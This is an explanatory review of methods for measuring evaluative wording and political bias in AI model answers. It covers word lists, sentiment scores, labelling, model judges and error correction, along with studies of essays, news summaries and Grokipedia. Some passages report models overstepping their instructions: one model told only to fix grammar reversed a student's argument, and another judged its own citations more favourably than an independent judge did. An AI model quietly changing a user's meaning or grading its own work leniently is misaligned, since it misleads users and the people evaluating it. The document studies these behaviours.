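The grader combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and slightly slanted prompts produced little or no bias, but charged ones produced a moderate amount. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. This could reflect a political lean in the models, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative than the conservative ones, since it is hard to write two equally strong insults.

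An "unfortunately" about the climate bill would count as personal political expression, which OpenAI found to be one of the three most common faults. But that category also includes open statements of opinion, and OpenAI didn't count evaluative adverbs separately. The results for neutral prompts are the most relevant to evaluative leakage, because a charged question already contains a judgement. They suggest that these models seldom took sides when the user hadn't. However, OpenAI was assessing its own products, and the grader was one of the models under test.

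OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. The figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, for example, up to 1% of the political responses could show signs of bias.

Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. This could support the view that neutrality is impossible, since people trying to write objective answers failed by their own standard. But the grader had instructions to list every relevant issue, so it may find problems in any answer. Either way, it makes more sense to compare a model's score with the reference answers' scores than with zero, which may be unattainable.

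The rubric also requires someone to decide which viewpoints are legitimate before scoring begins, because it penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". That decision may be easy for tax policy, but on many other subjects people disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate.

The models in this test are no longer current. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August. Its researchers told Axios that they would publish more results on political bias in the months after the October 2025 test.

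In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader test, which covers every part of the Model Spec that concerns text conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts, each with a short rubric, and a grader that rates answers from 1 to 7. Only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

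GPT-4o followed the Model Spec as a whole less closely than o3, although it scored better on political bias. The new prompts cover 225 separate points in the document, with fewer than three prompts per point. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view", and it is too coarse to show how well a model follows any single rule, such as the one against subjective terms.

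## How to measure evaluation in model answers

OpenAI's score for political bias can't show how often models write "unfortunately" in factual answers. Researchers can count such words with anything from a short word list to another language model, and each method makes different mistakes. Suppose a user asks what happened in Ireland's Great Famine, and a model gives this invented answer:

> A potato disease struck Ireland in 1845, and about a million people died of hunger and disease over the next seven years. In 1847 the government opened soup kitchens, which fed three million people a day at their peak. Unfortunately, it closed them that autumn. Some historians have called the decision callous. Irish farms kept exporting grain throughout the famine.

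Only "Unfortunately" is evaluative leakage. "Callous" is the historians' word, and the last sentence is worded neutrally, though it may make a reader angry. An accurate method would therefore find one marker, but it would not show whether that marker is warranted.

### Word lists

The easiest method is to write a list of evaluative markers and have a program count them. With a list containing "unfortunately", "sadly" and "tragically", the program correctly finds one marker in the famine answer. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same number, and running it on a million answers takes very little computation.

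Longer word lists catch more evaluation but also produce more false matches. Adding "callous" would catch models that use it in their own voice, but it would also raise the count for the famine answer to two, because the program doesn't distinguish the model's own judgments from those it reports. Even a short list counts every "Unfortunately, I can't help with that", so the researcher has to remove refusals first. A list of adverbs also misses loaded verbs such as "robbed".

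Reading a sample of the matches shows how models usually use a word on the list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check on 164,000 explanations by models. The researchers wanted to count hedges and had considered including "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid". When they read 200 uses, they found no hedges. About two thirds were assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". The researchers dropped the three words, which were common enough that much of the count would have been moral approval rather than doubt. A list of evaluative words needs the same check, to avoid counting hedges as evaluation.

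### Sentiment scores

A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text is. VADER, a widely used program, has a list of words, each with a value. According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the values, adjusts them by a set of rules and scales the total to between −1 and +1.

Suppose a word list gives −2 to every negative word. In the famine answer, "disease" appears twice, and "died", "hunger" and "famine" once each, which makes −10. "Unfortunately" and "callous" bring the total to −14. Deleting "Unfortunately" removes all the leakage, but the total is still −12, because most of the score comes from words that describe the famine. An answer about a record harvest could contain "unfortunately" and still score above zero.

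Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) met the same problem in *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, when they asked people to label 1,592 quotations from news articles. At first the annotators agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60% when the instructions told them to label only the speaker's sentiment about the person or thing under discussion, and to ignore whether the news was good or bad. After further rules, such as not relying on background knowledge, agreement averaged 81%. Much of the early disagreement evidently arose because the annotators understood the task differently.

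Balahur and colleagues also tried making their program ignore words that define a news topic, such as "crisis" and "disaster". In the famine answer, this would remove "died", "hunger", "disease" and "famine" and leave "Unfortunately" and "callous". That is a big improvement, but a program that ignores "disaster" will also miss the evaluation in "the policy was a disaster".

Even with this refinement, word lists varied greatly in quality. Labelling every quotation neutral would have been right 61% of the time, and most of the lists did worse. The best combination reached 82% by looking only at words close to the name of the person or thing. Its most common error was missing opinions without sentiment words, such as "We have given X enough time". Such misses matter less for evaluative leakage, which includes only evaluation in the wording itself.

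A sentiment score also doesn't show which side a writer is on. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out that a message supporting a politician can be strongly negative in tone, and that a writer can report an opponent's defeat in neutral language. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) found that even entirely correct sentiment labels are not enough to predict a writer's position, so better sentiment software would not solve the problem.

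Sentiment scores are more useful for comparing two answers that give the same facts. If one answer about a famine scores −14 and the other −12, the subject can't explain the difference. But two answers rarely give exactly the same facts.

### Labelling phrases

In span labelling, a person marks each evaluative phrase in an answer and records whose view it expresses and what it is about. In the famine answer, the labeller would mark "Unfortunately" as the model's own evaluation of the closure of the soup kitchens and attribute "callous" to the historians. This method gives the right count of the model's evaluations and shows what the model is evaluating, but it is slow, and labellers have to agree on where each phrase begins and ends.

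Wikipedia editors have produced a large set of similar labels through their ordinary editing. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) describes 55,503 pairs of sentences in which an editor changed or deleted a single word to make an article more neutral, and that word serves as the label. These pairs come from a larger collection that also includes edits to words that make a claim sound more or less believable, so a program trained on the larger collection would learn to flag those words as well as evaluative ones.

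*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives better evidence that span labelling works on the answers of AI models. The researchers gave models false statements and labelled phrases in the replies as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. On 200 lines of English, two native speakers reached a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between a Gemini model and the human labellers was 0.78. For the phrases themselves, the F1 score was 0.77 both between two people and between people and the model. F1 falls when a labeller marks wrong phrases or misses right ones.

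These categories are easier to label than evaluation in general, because each phrase responds to one statement that the annotators can see. "Praise" is the category closest to an evaluative marker, and its labelling depended on the language. Both German annotators did not count some adjectives as praise, including the German words for "vivid" and "practical", although the lead annotator had accepted their English translations.

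### Labelling sentences

Researchers can label whole sentences to avoid disagreements about where an evaluative phrase begins. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a program that labels each sentence in news as subjective or objective, with an F1 of 0.78 in English. Appraisal theory divides evaluation more finely into affect (feelings), judgement (conduct) and appreciation (things).

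*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, a case study from July 2026, tested how reliably people and models apply these categories. After a semester of training, twenty-four linguistics students labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, two from each of eleven fields. They first decided whether a sentence was evaluative and then chose a category. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences as a standard, and three language models did the same task.

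The table gives the average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

| Labellers compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
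| Qwen with the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the senior researcher at least as well as the trained students did, but none of the agreement figures is good. Judgement of people's conduct was the hardest category for the students and for two of the three models. This is a problem for studies of political answers, where much of the evaluation concerns what governments and politicians did.

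The models also tended to miss evaluative sentences. When Llama or Mistral labelled a sentence evaluative, the label was right about nine times in ten, but both missed many that the senior researcher had marked. The instructions encouraged caution, which probably contributed. Training Qwen on some of the senior researcher's labels raised its F1 for evaluative sentences from 0.69 to 0.77, though Qwen got worse at telling the categories apart.

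Some of the human mistakes were simple lapses, such as when one student labelled "And I remember we got really badly lost" as not evaluative. Others came from the method. The guidelines asked for the overall evaluative meaning of a sentence and didn't say whether implied evaluation counted. In a sentence where biologists "get furious" because "we have absolutely no evidence" of life beyond Earth, one student labelled only the first clause and another only the second. Two of three people found an evaluation in "We have knowledge".

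Labelling the famine answer would cause similar trouble. Some annotators would read "Irish farms kept exporting grain throughout the famine" as an accusation, and others would see only a fact. They would probably agree that the sentence about closing the soup kitchens is evaluative, but the label wouldn't show that this was because of one adverb. The researchers now think that annotators should mark the specific words behind each label and have guidelines on whether to include implied evaluation.

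Agreement could be higher on short factual answers, because TED talks are persuasive and full of opinions, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker. The low figures are still a good reason not to rely on unchecked sentence labels.

### Taking a position without "I think"

Models can express a view without saying that it is their own. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, July 2026) measured this by putting 104 questions and claims to eight models in five ways. The baseline wording was "what is your take?" Three others asked what experts generally hold, what the model's personal position was, and what range of opinions exists. In the fifth, the user called the answer fairly clear-cut and asked whether the model agreed. Each model therefore gave 520 answers, each in plain prose of at most 150 words.

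Liu and Ren first counted phrases from two word lists. One contains phrases such as "I think" and "in my view", and the other contains phrases such as "experts argue" and "research shows". The attribution rate is the share of these phrases that refer to the model itself:

attribution rate = own-view phrases / (own-view phrases + other-view phrases)

An answer with three phrases like "I think" and one like "experts argue" would have a rate of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The famine answer contains no phrase from either list, since "some historians have called" isn't on them. Its rate would be 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the calculation would exclude it. If it had said that "many people" died, the program would have counted this as a report of other people's views, because "many people" is on the second list.

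The other measure requires someone to read the sentences. Two model judges from different companies labelled each sentence as a factual statement or report of others' views, as the model's own stance, or as filler. The stance content density is the share of substantive sentences that express a stance:

stance content density = stance sentences / (stance sentences + factual or reporting sentences)

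A label counted only if both judges chose it. If they disagreed, the sentence was labelled as filler and left out of the calculation. Suppose the judges agree that an answer has two stance sentences and four factual ones, and disagree about another four. The density is 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. It should have been 0.60 if all four disputed sentences expressed a stance, and 0.20 if none did. Liu and Ren didn't record how often the judges disagreed, so nobody can tell how much this rule affected the results.

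At baseline, most models had a density between 0.27 and 0.48, meaning that roughly a quarter to a half of their substantive sentences took a position. Their attribution rate was near zero, so they almost never marked these positions with phrases such as "I think". A researcher who searched only for first-person phrases would have concluded that the models were neutral. This is the study's main lesson for measuring evaluation, and it also applies to "unfortunately", which a writer can use to express a view without saying whose it is.

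The figures do not measure the rate of evaluative leakage, however, because "What is your take?" asks the models for an opinion. The density fell to near zero when the prompt asked instead what experts believe or asked for the range of existing opinions. Those requests are closer to a factual question, and the models mostly answered them by reporting.

The mix of topics also affects the averages. Only 24 of the 104 items were factual questions from academic subjects, such as why enzymes speed up chemical reactions. The others included policy claims, choices between values and judgements of art. Liu and Ren gave no results by type of item, so the same averages could have come from models that took no positions on the 24 factual items and had densities of 0.35 to 0.62 on the other 80.

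A density near zero doesn't show that the models avoided words like "unfortunately", either. The judges were told to label each sentence by its main function and to choose "stance" only when the writer's viewpoint was clearly in the foreground. "Unfortunately, it closed them that autumn" is mainly a statement of fact. If both judges called it factual, the famine answer's density would be 0 / 5, and if they disagreed, 0 / 4. The density would be 1 / 5, or 0.20, only if both called it a stance.

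Liu and Ren also had no human labels to check the judges against. They say that a set of human labels is among the most valuable things they could add.

### Model judges

In principle, a model judge can do the work of a careful human labeller for much less money. For the famine answer, the instruction could be to list every word or phrase in which the writer, not someone quoted, presents something as good or bad. A capable model should return "Unfortunately" and leave out "callous". With a vaguer question, such as whether the answer is biased, the judge might also consider the choice of facts, which would make the result hard to interpret.

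Early AI judges were poor at a related task, identifying biased Wikipedia edits. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) reports that models did this with 64% accuracy, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Some models flagged too many edits and others too few.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports much better results with ten recent models. The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences from 1 to 7, and their ratings differed from the average of ten people's ratings by a mean of 0.37 points per sentence. VADER and a similar program, TextBlob, had larger errors on individual sentences, but these mostly cancelled out across the whole set. Word-list software may therefore be adequate for an average over many texts but unreliable for any particular one.

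Judges did worse at rating toxicity, which people also disagreed about more. For both tasks, whether the ratings were too high or too low depended largely on the choice of model. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models.

In one study, judges marked answers to difficult questions as right or wrong. Their accuracy averaged 96.5%, but judges with similar accuracy made opposite kinds of mistake, some accepting wrong answers and others rejecting right ones. Accepted wrong answers made up 81% of the mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. A judge that flags too many evaluative markers raises the measured rate and one that flags too few lowers it, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the rate is right.

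This is good evidence that current models can rate sentiment, but a perfect sentiment judge would still rate the famine answer as very negative. Deciding whether the writer added a judgement is a different and probably more subjective task, so researchers need to check model judges on it, but few do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly checked it against people.

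### A protocol for factual answers

To measure evaluative leakage, a researcher has to start with prompts that ask only for description or explanation, such as "What happened to the bill?" rather than "What is your take on the bill?" The prompts should contain no evaluation and should not request a warm or lively style. They should cover disasters and politics but also dull subjects such as parking rules, where words like "unfortunately" would show a habit unrelated to suffering. Each prompt should run several times, because a model may write "unfortunately" in one answer and leave it out of the next. Some prompts can be paired so that they describe opposite outcomes, to test for a disposition.

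The rate of evaluative markers in a model's answers is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. A rate of 5%, for example, could be higher or lower than people would produce. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a good design for this comparison in a study of citations. The researchers took 63,944 passages from 1,746 research papers and removed the sentence that cited earlier work. A model saw the sentences before and after, the section heading and the number of works cited, and wrote a replacement. Each model sentence therefore had a human counterpart in the same place. The papers were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the originals.

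The simplest human baseline for factual answers is to pay people to answer the same questions at about the same length. Encyclopedia passages are cheaper, but their editors remove words like "unfortunately", so almost any model's answers would seem evaluative by comparison. Comparing them with letters and forum posts would make them seem more neutral. The best comparison is probably with people who know the subject and are explaining it to a stranger.

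Labellers should mark each evaluative phrase and record who makes the evaluation and what it is about. They should leave out refusals, reported opinions and condolences. It also helps to report sentence adverbs separately from loaded nouns and verbs, because labellers will agree more about the adverbs.

Researchers should report both the share of answers with at least one marker and the number of markers per 1,000 words. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of a model's 100 answers contain one marker each, and that 6 of 100 human answers do. The model's share is twice as high, but if its answers average 300 words and the human ones 100, its rate is lower, at 0.4 markers per 1,000 words compared with 0.6. The share shows how often a user will encounter an evaluation, while the rate is better for comparing writing styles. Rates for single short answers are not worth reporting because one marker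 affects them so much. The famine answer, with one marker in 60 words, has a rate of about 17 per 1,000.

People who don't know whether a model or a person wrote each answer should do some of the labelling. Someone who expects chatbots to gush may find more evaluation in an answer they know a chatbot wrote. Headings, bullet points and bold type can reveal that a model wrote an answer, so the researcher should remove them first. People should label some human answers and some model answers, to test whether a model judge treats the two alike.

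Liu and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three human annotators and found a kappa of 0.60. Repeating the labelling with a second judge confirmed the main result. Their study also shows why a model shouldn't label its own text. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 75% of its own citations as supporting the cited work, while the independent judge labelled only 38% that way.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

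A judge that has labelled thousands of answers will have missed some markers and imagined others. If people have labelled a sample of the same answers, a researcher can estimate how often each mistake happens and correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of answers with a marker that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of answers without one that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

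true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%.

If 39 of 1,000 answers contain a marker, and the judge flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it flags about 31 answers correctly and 29 wrongly. This gives a measured rate of 6%, compared with a true rate of 3.9%, and nearly half of the flagged answers are false alarms. With these error rates, the judge's figure is too high whenever the true rate is below about 13%. Evaluative markers could easily be rarer than that, so uncorrected rates may often overstate how common they are.

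Such error rates are realistic for some tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, when judging whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). A judge of evaluative wording could be more or less accurate.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the human sample. Suppose people have labelled 200 answers, 100 as containing a marker and 100 as containing none, and the judge wrongly flagged 3 of the 100 without a marker. The corrected rate is then 3.9%. It would be 6.3% if the judge had wrongly flagged 1, and 1.3% if it had wrongly flagged 5. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval. With 1,000 test answers and these 200 human labels, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 8%, which is too wide to be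 of much use.

Labelling 1,000 answers without a marker, instead of 100, narrows the interval to between about 1.6% and 6.5%. When markers are rare, human labellers should therefore spend most of their time on answers without one. Answers with a marker are harder to collect, because at a true rate of 3.9% someone would have to read about 2,500 answers to find 100. A researcher could save time by inserting markers into neutral answers, but the judge might spot inserted markers more easily than natural ones.

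The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the denominator is then small. With a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.60, the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is only 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points. Using one human sample to correct the results for several models also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. If the judge misses more evaluation in one model's answers because the wording is subtler, the correction will make that model look too neutral.

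### When nobody finds a marker

If a model uses evaluative markers in 0.3% of its answers, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent answers is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A researcher who finds none in a sample of that size therefore can't rule out a rate of about 0.3% at the usual 95% level. For a hypothetical chatbot that gives 100 million factual answers a day, that rate would mean 300,000 answers a day with an evaluation nobody requested.

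This calculation assumes the reader misses nothing. If a method finds only 80% of the answers with markers, the upper limit rises to about 0.37%, and if it finds 20%, to about 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, warns that a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate without independent human data. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 should raise about 30 false alarms in 1,000 answers without markers. If it raises none, it is probably not behaving as it did on the human sample, and the researcher should check it again before trusting the zero.

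## Whether models add evaluation or remove it

No published study seems to have counted how often the models of 2025 and 2026 use words like "unfortunately" when answering plain factual questions. Researchers have studied essays, edited drafts, news summaries and encyclopedia articles, with conflicting results. GPT-4 expressed less attitude in its essays than students did in theirs, but newer models added emotional words when they edited students' essays. Models' news summaries were mostly calmer than the original articles, though some were more alarming.

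Two studies from October 2026 come close to counting evaluative words directly. *Pushback in a Haystack* labels praise in models' replies to false statements, such as calling a statement "insightful" or "beautiful". But this praise is for what the user said, not for the events or people an answer describes.

*Not X, but When* (2026) examines the overuse of "not X but Y" in Chinese, but its design would also suit a study of "unfortunately". The researchers compared how often models and people used the construction, then checked whether each use was called for. They judged 64% of 33 human uses substantive and 33% optional, compared with 46% and 53% of 307 model uses. A study of "unfortunately" would also need to give people and models the same questions, which *Not X, but When* did not do.

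### Writing from scratch

*Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compares 145 argumentative essays by GPT-4, each about 500 words long, with 145 A-level essays by British students on the same topics. The topics included fox hunting, boxing and Britain's relationship with the EU. Jiang and Hyland searched both sets for 140 stance markers and read every match to check that it expressed a stance.

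GPT-4 used 1.68 attitude markers per 1,000 words, and the students used 3.22. The students wrote "unfortunately" ten times. GPT-4 never did, though at the students' rate it would have used the word about nine times.

Many of these attitude markers are not evaluative. The most common was "even" for the students and "essential" for GPT-4. Without "even", "essential", "important" and "importantly", the rates fall to about 0.5 per 1,000 words for GPT-4 and 1.3 for the students. The gap is wider for words that are more likely to call something good or bad.

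The result is surprising because the prompt asked for "a persuasive writing style". A model that avoids "unfortunately" even when arguing about fox hunting might also avoid it in a factual answer. But the prompt also told GPT-4 that it was an expert in academic writing, and GPT-4 wrote very impersonally, using "I" once while the students used it 243 times. Chatbots are usually more conversational when they answer questions. GPT-4 also wrote its essays in batches, such as 16 at once on transport, so they may resemble each other more than essays by 145 different people. The model is now several generations old.

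Zanotto and Aroyehun (2024), in *Human Variability vs. Machine Consistency*, found a similar difference with even older models. They analysed 71,027 English texts. Some were Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts by people, and five models wrote the rest to match. For an encyclopedia article, for example, the model received only the title. The human texts contained more emotion, especially negative emotion, as measured with a list that rates words for emotions such as anger, fear and joy. Zanotto and Aroyehun suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless may have suppressed emotion in their texts.

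Some of these texts are closer to factual answers than a persuasive essay is. However, Zanotto and Aroyehun averaged the emotion scores over all four kinds of text, so angry Reddit posts could account for much of the difference. Their word list also can't distinguish an article about a war from an article that deplores one.

### Editing what people wrote

Models seem to do the opposite when they edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a draft and revised it after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

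They measured emotional vocabulary with a word list related to the one Zanotto and Aroyehun used. In general revisions, the models increased the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions usually changed each category by less than 5%. The models' increases are large, but much smaller than the "roughly doubling" described in the paper's introduction.

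Part of the rise could come from the models cutting other words. A 500-word draft with 20 positive words has 40 per 1,000. If a model deletes 50 pronouns and articles but keeps the positive words, the density rises to about 44 per 1,000. The models did cut many pronouns, but an effect of this size, about 11%, is too small to explain the whole increase. They also used 57–90% more adjectives, so they were probably adding description too.

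Some revisions changed what the essays argued. One student wrote that both sides had valid points but that the benefits of self-driving cars stood out. GPT-5 mini's revision called further investment and deployment "the responsible course", a stronger, moral judgement. Another student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps", while still concluding that America was not ready. A count of emotional words would largely miss this change.

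More emotional vocabulary also doesn't mean taking sides more often. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini. A model judge labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini than among people without access to it. The experiment used a different model and task from the editing study, so it does not show that the same essays became both more emotional and more neutral. But it fits the earlier evidence that emotional tone is a poor guide to a writer's position.

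Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, used the same collection of student essays, along with other argumentative texts, and found a slight drift towards neutral. They asked several models to improve the texts and scored the results with a sentiment classifier that runs from −1 to +1. With Llama 3.1, the strongest model they tested, the average score fell from 0.13 to 0.11. About 46% of texts became more negative and 27% became more positive. A change of only 20% from the original score counted as a shift, so a text that started at 0.10 had to move by just 0.02. Very short German texts became much more positive instead.

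The human revisions again changed little. Huber and Niklaus scored the students' first, second and third drafts, and the average was 0.11 each time.

Different measures could explain part of the conflict between the two editing studies. Suppose a draft contains ten positive and ten negative words, and a model raises each number to 14. A word count like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used would show a 40% increase in emotional words, while a score for overall sentiment could show no change because the balance between positive and negative is the same. But the studies also differed in their models and prompts, and Huber and Niklaus gave the models no expert feedback. Running Huber and Niklaus's classifier on the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues' models edited would show how much of the conflict comes from the difference in measures.

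Editing can add interpretation without adding emotion. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models rewrote personal stories, abstract language rose by 0.58 standard deviations and clauses describing events fell by 0.31. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced these changes to 0.14 and 0.01. An abstract sentence such as "it was a difficult period" leaves more room for judgement than a list of what happened, though abstract sentences need not be evaluative.

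In all these experiments, the model was working on someone's argument or story and was usually asked to improve it. The increases in emotional vocabulary may not carry over to factual answers, because a user who asks what happened to a bill gives the model no draft to improve.

### Summarising the news

Summaries are closer to the central case because the user asks only for what an article reports. The largest test is by Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026 they opened every article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and used each browser's built-in summary button. This produced 41,331 summaries like those ordinary users see.

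A classifier labelled each article and summary as negative or not, and GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear. The table gives averages for the three browsers.

| Measure | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

About half of the articles were negative to begin with. The typical browser therefore made about 2,350 negative articles neutral and about 620 neutral ones negative, a ratio of nearly four to one. Only 22% of articles, however, were free of fear, so the 11.7% comes to about 360 articles per browser, or less than 3% of the total.

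Classifier errors can look like changes in evaluation. On a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the negativity labels matched human ones 85% of the time. If the errors on an article and its summary were independent, the classifier would report a change in about a quarter of pairs where nothing had changed. The errors are probably not independent, since a summary repeats much of the article's wording. Random errors would also produce roughly as many changes in each direction, so they don't explain why softening was so much more common. The figure for added fear is less reliable, because those labels matched human ones only 74% of the time.

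Xia and colleagues also measured personal tone, the extent to which a text puts the writer's opinions or individual people's stories ahead of the facts. This is the closest of their measures to evaluation in the writer's own voice. Summaries reduced it for 72.7% of the articles that had it and increased it for only 1.7% of those where it could rise. But removing a personal story lowers the score as much as removing an opinion does, so these figures don't show how often summaries removed evaluation.

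The browsers removed praise more often than criticism, softening 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues read a sample and concluded that favourable articles often relied on positive framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily leave out. Hostile articles more often consisted of substantive criticism, which an accurate summary has to report. This difference in content probably explains part of the gap, but Edge also seemed to soften pro-Republican articles more than their content required.

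To find out how summaries became more negative, Xia and colleagues read 159 neutral articles that all three browsers had summarised negatively, and 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries from all three browsers did. The summaries condensed criticism, left out the context that softened it and dropped hedges, but they rarely invented anything. One article spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" from government savings, with quotations from both sides. Its summaries opened by stating outright that the cheques would almost certainly never arrive. Another article gave a nuanced account of a Democratic primary, and its summaries used words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict".

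"Flashpoint" is a good candidate for evaluative leakage, since it presents the contest as dangerous and the summary could have called it a primary. Other cases are weaker candidates, such as an article that reported that firefighters had a fire under control and then described how it started. The summaries put these events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out, and the fear rating rose although the summaries added no judgement.

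An earlier study found less softening. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

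GPT-3.5 changed the sentiment from negative to neutral in 11.2% of all interview summaries and from neutral to negative in 8.6%. The browser figures are shares of the negative or neutral articles only, and as shares of all summaries they are about 17% and 4.5%. The browsers therefore changed negative to neutral more often than GPT-3.5 did, and neutral to negative less often. This could be because the browsers used newer models or because edited articles differ from conversations. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down enthusiasm as well as complaint.

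### Encyclopedia articles

An encyclopedia article is probably more like a factual answer than any of these other kinds of text. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written largely by the AI model Grok, opened in October 2025 with nearly 900,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), an early comparison of the two encyclopedias, noted shifts of tone in some articles but left the analysis of tone and style for later work.

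*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) examined the introductions of 374 articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. A model labelled each sentence by whether it praised or glorified its subject and whether it dwelt on disputes. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) identifies the labeller as Gemma 3 4B, which is a very small model for such a subtle task.

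Articles with many praising sentences in Wikipedia tended to have many in Grokipedia too. The correlations for praise were 0.47 for American politics, 0.65 for geopolitics and 0.54 for conspiracy theories, and those for conflict were similar. Hadad and colleagues conclude that the two encyclopedias frame their subjects in broadly similar ways. However, the correlations don't show whether Grokipedia contains more praise than Wikipedia. They would be perfect even if every Grokipedia introduction had exactly twice as many praising sentences. Grokipedia had also copied some popular Wikipedia articles unchanged, and any of these in the sample would make Grok's own writing seem more like Wikipedia's than it is.

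The exceptions were mostly political. Grokipedia praised Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and several of their allies more than Wikipedia did, and gave less space to controversy about them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites evidence that Wikipedia's articles are somewhat more negative about right-wing public figures than left-wing ones. Some of the extra praise could therefore be correcting a slant in Wikipedia, and some could be flattery, but counting sentences can't show how much of it is either. The Grokipedia results also don't show that other models would write about politicians in the same way.

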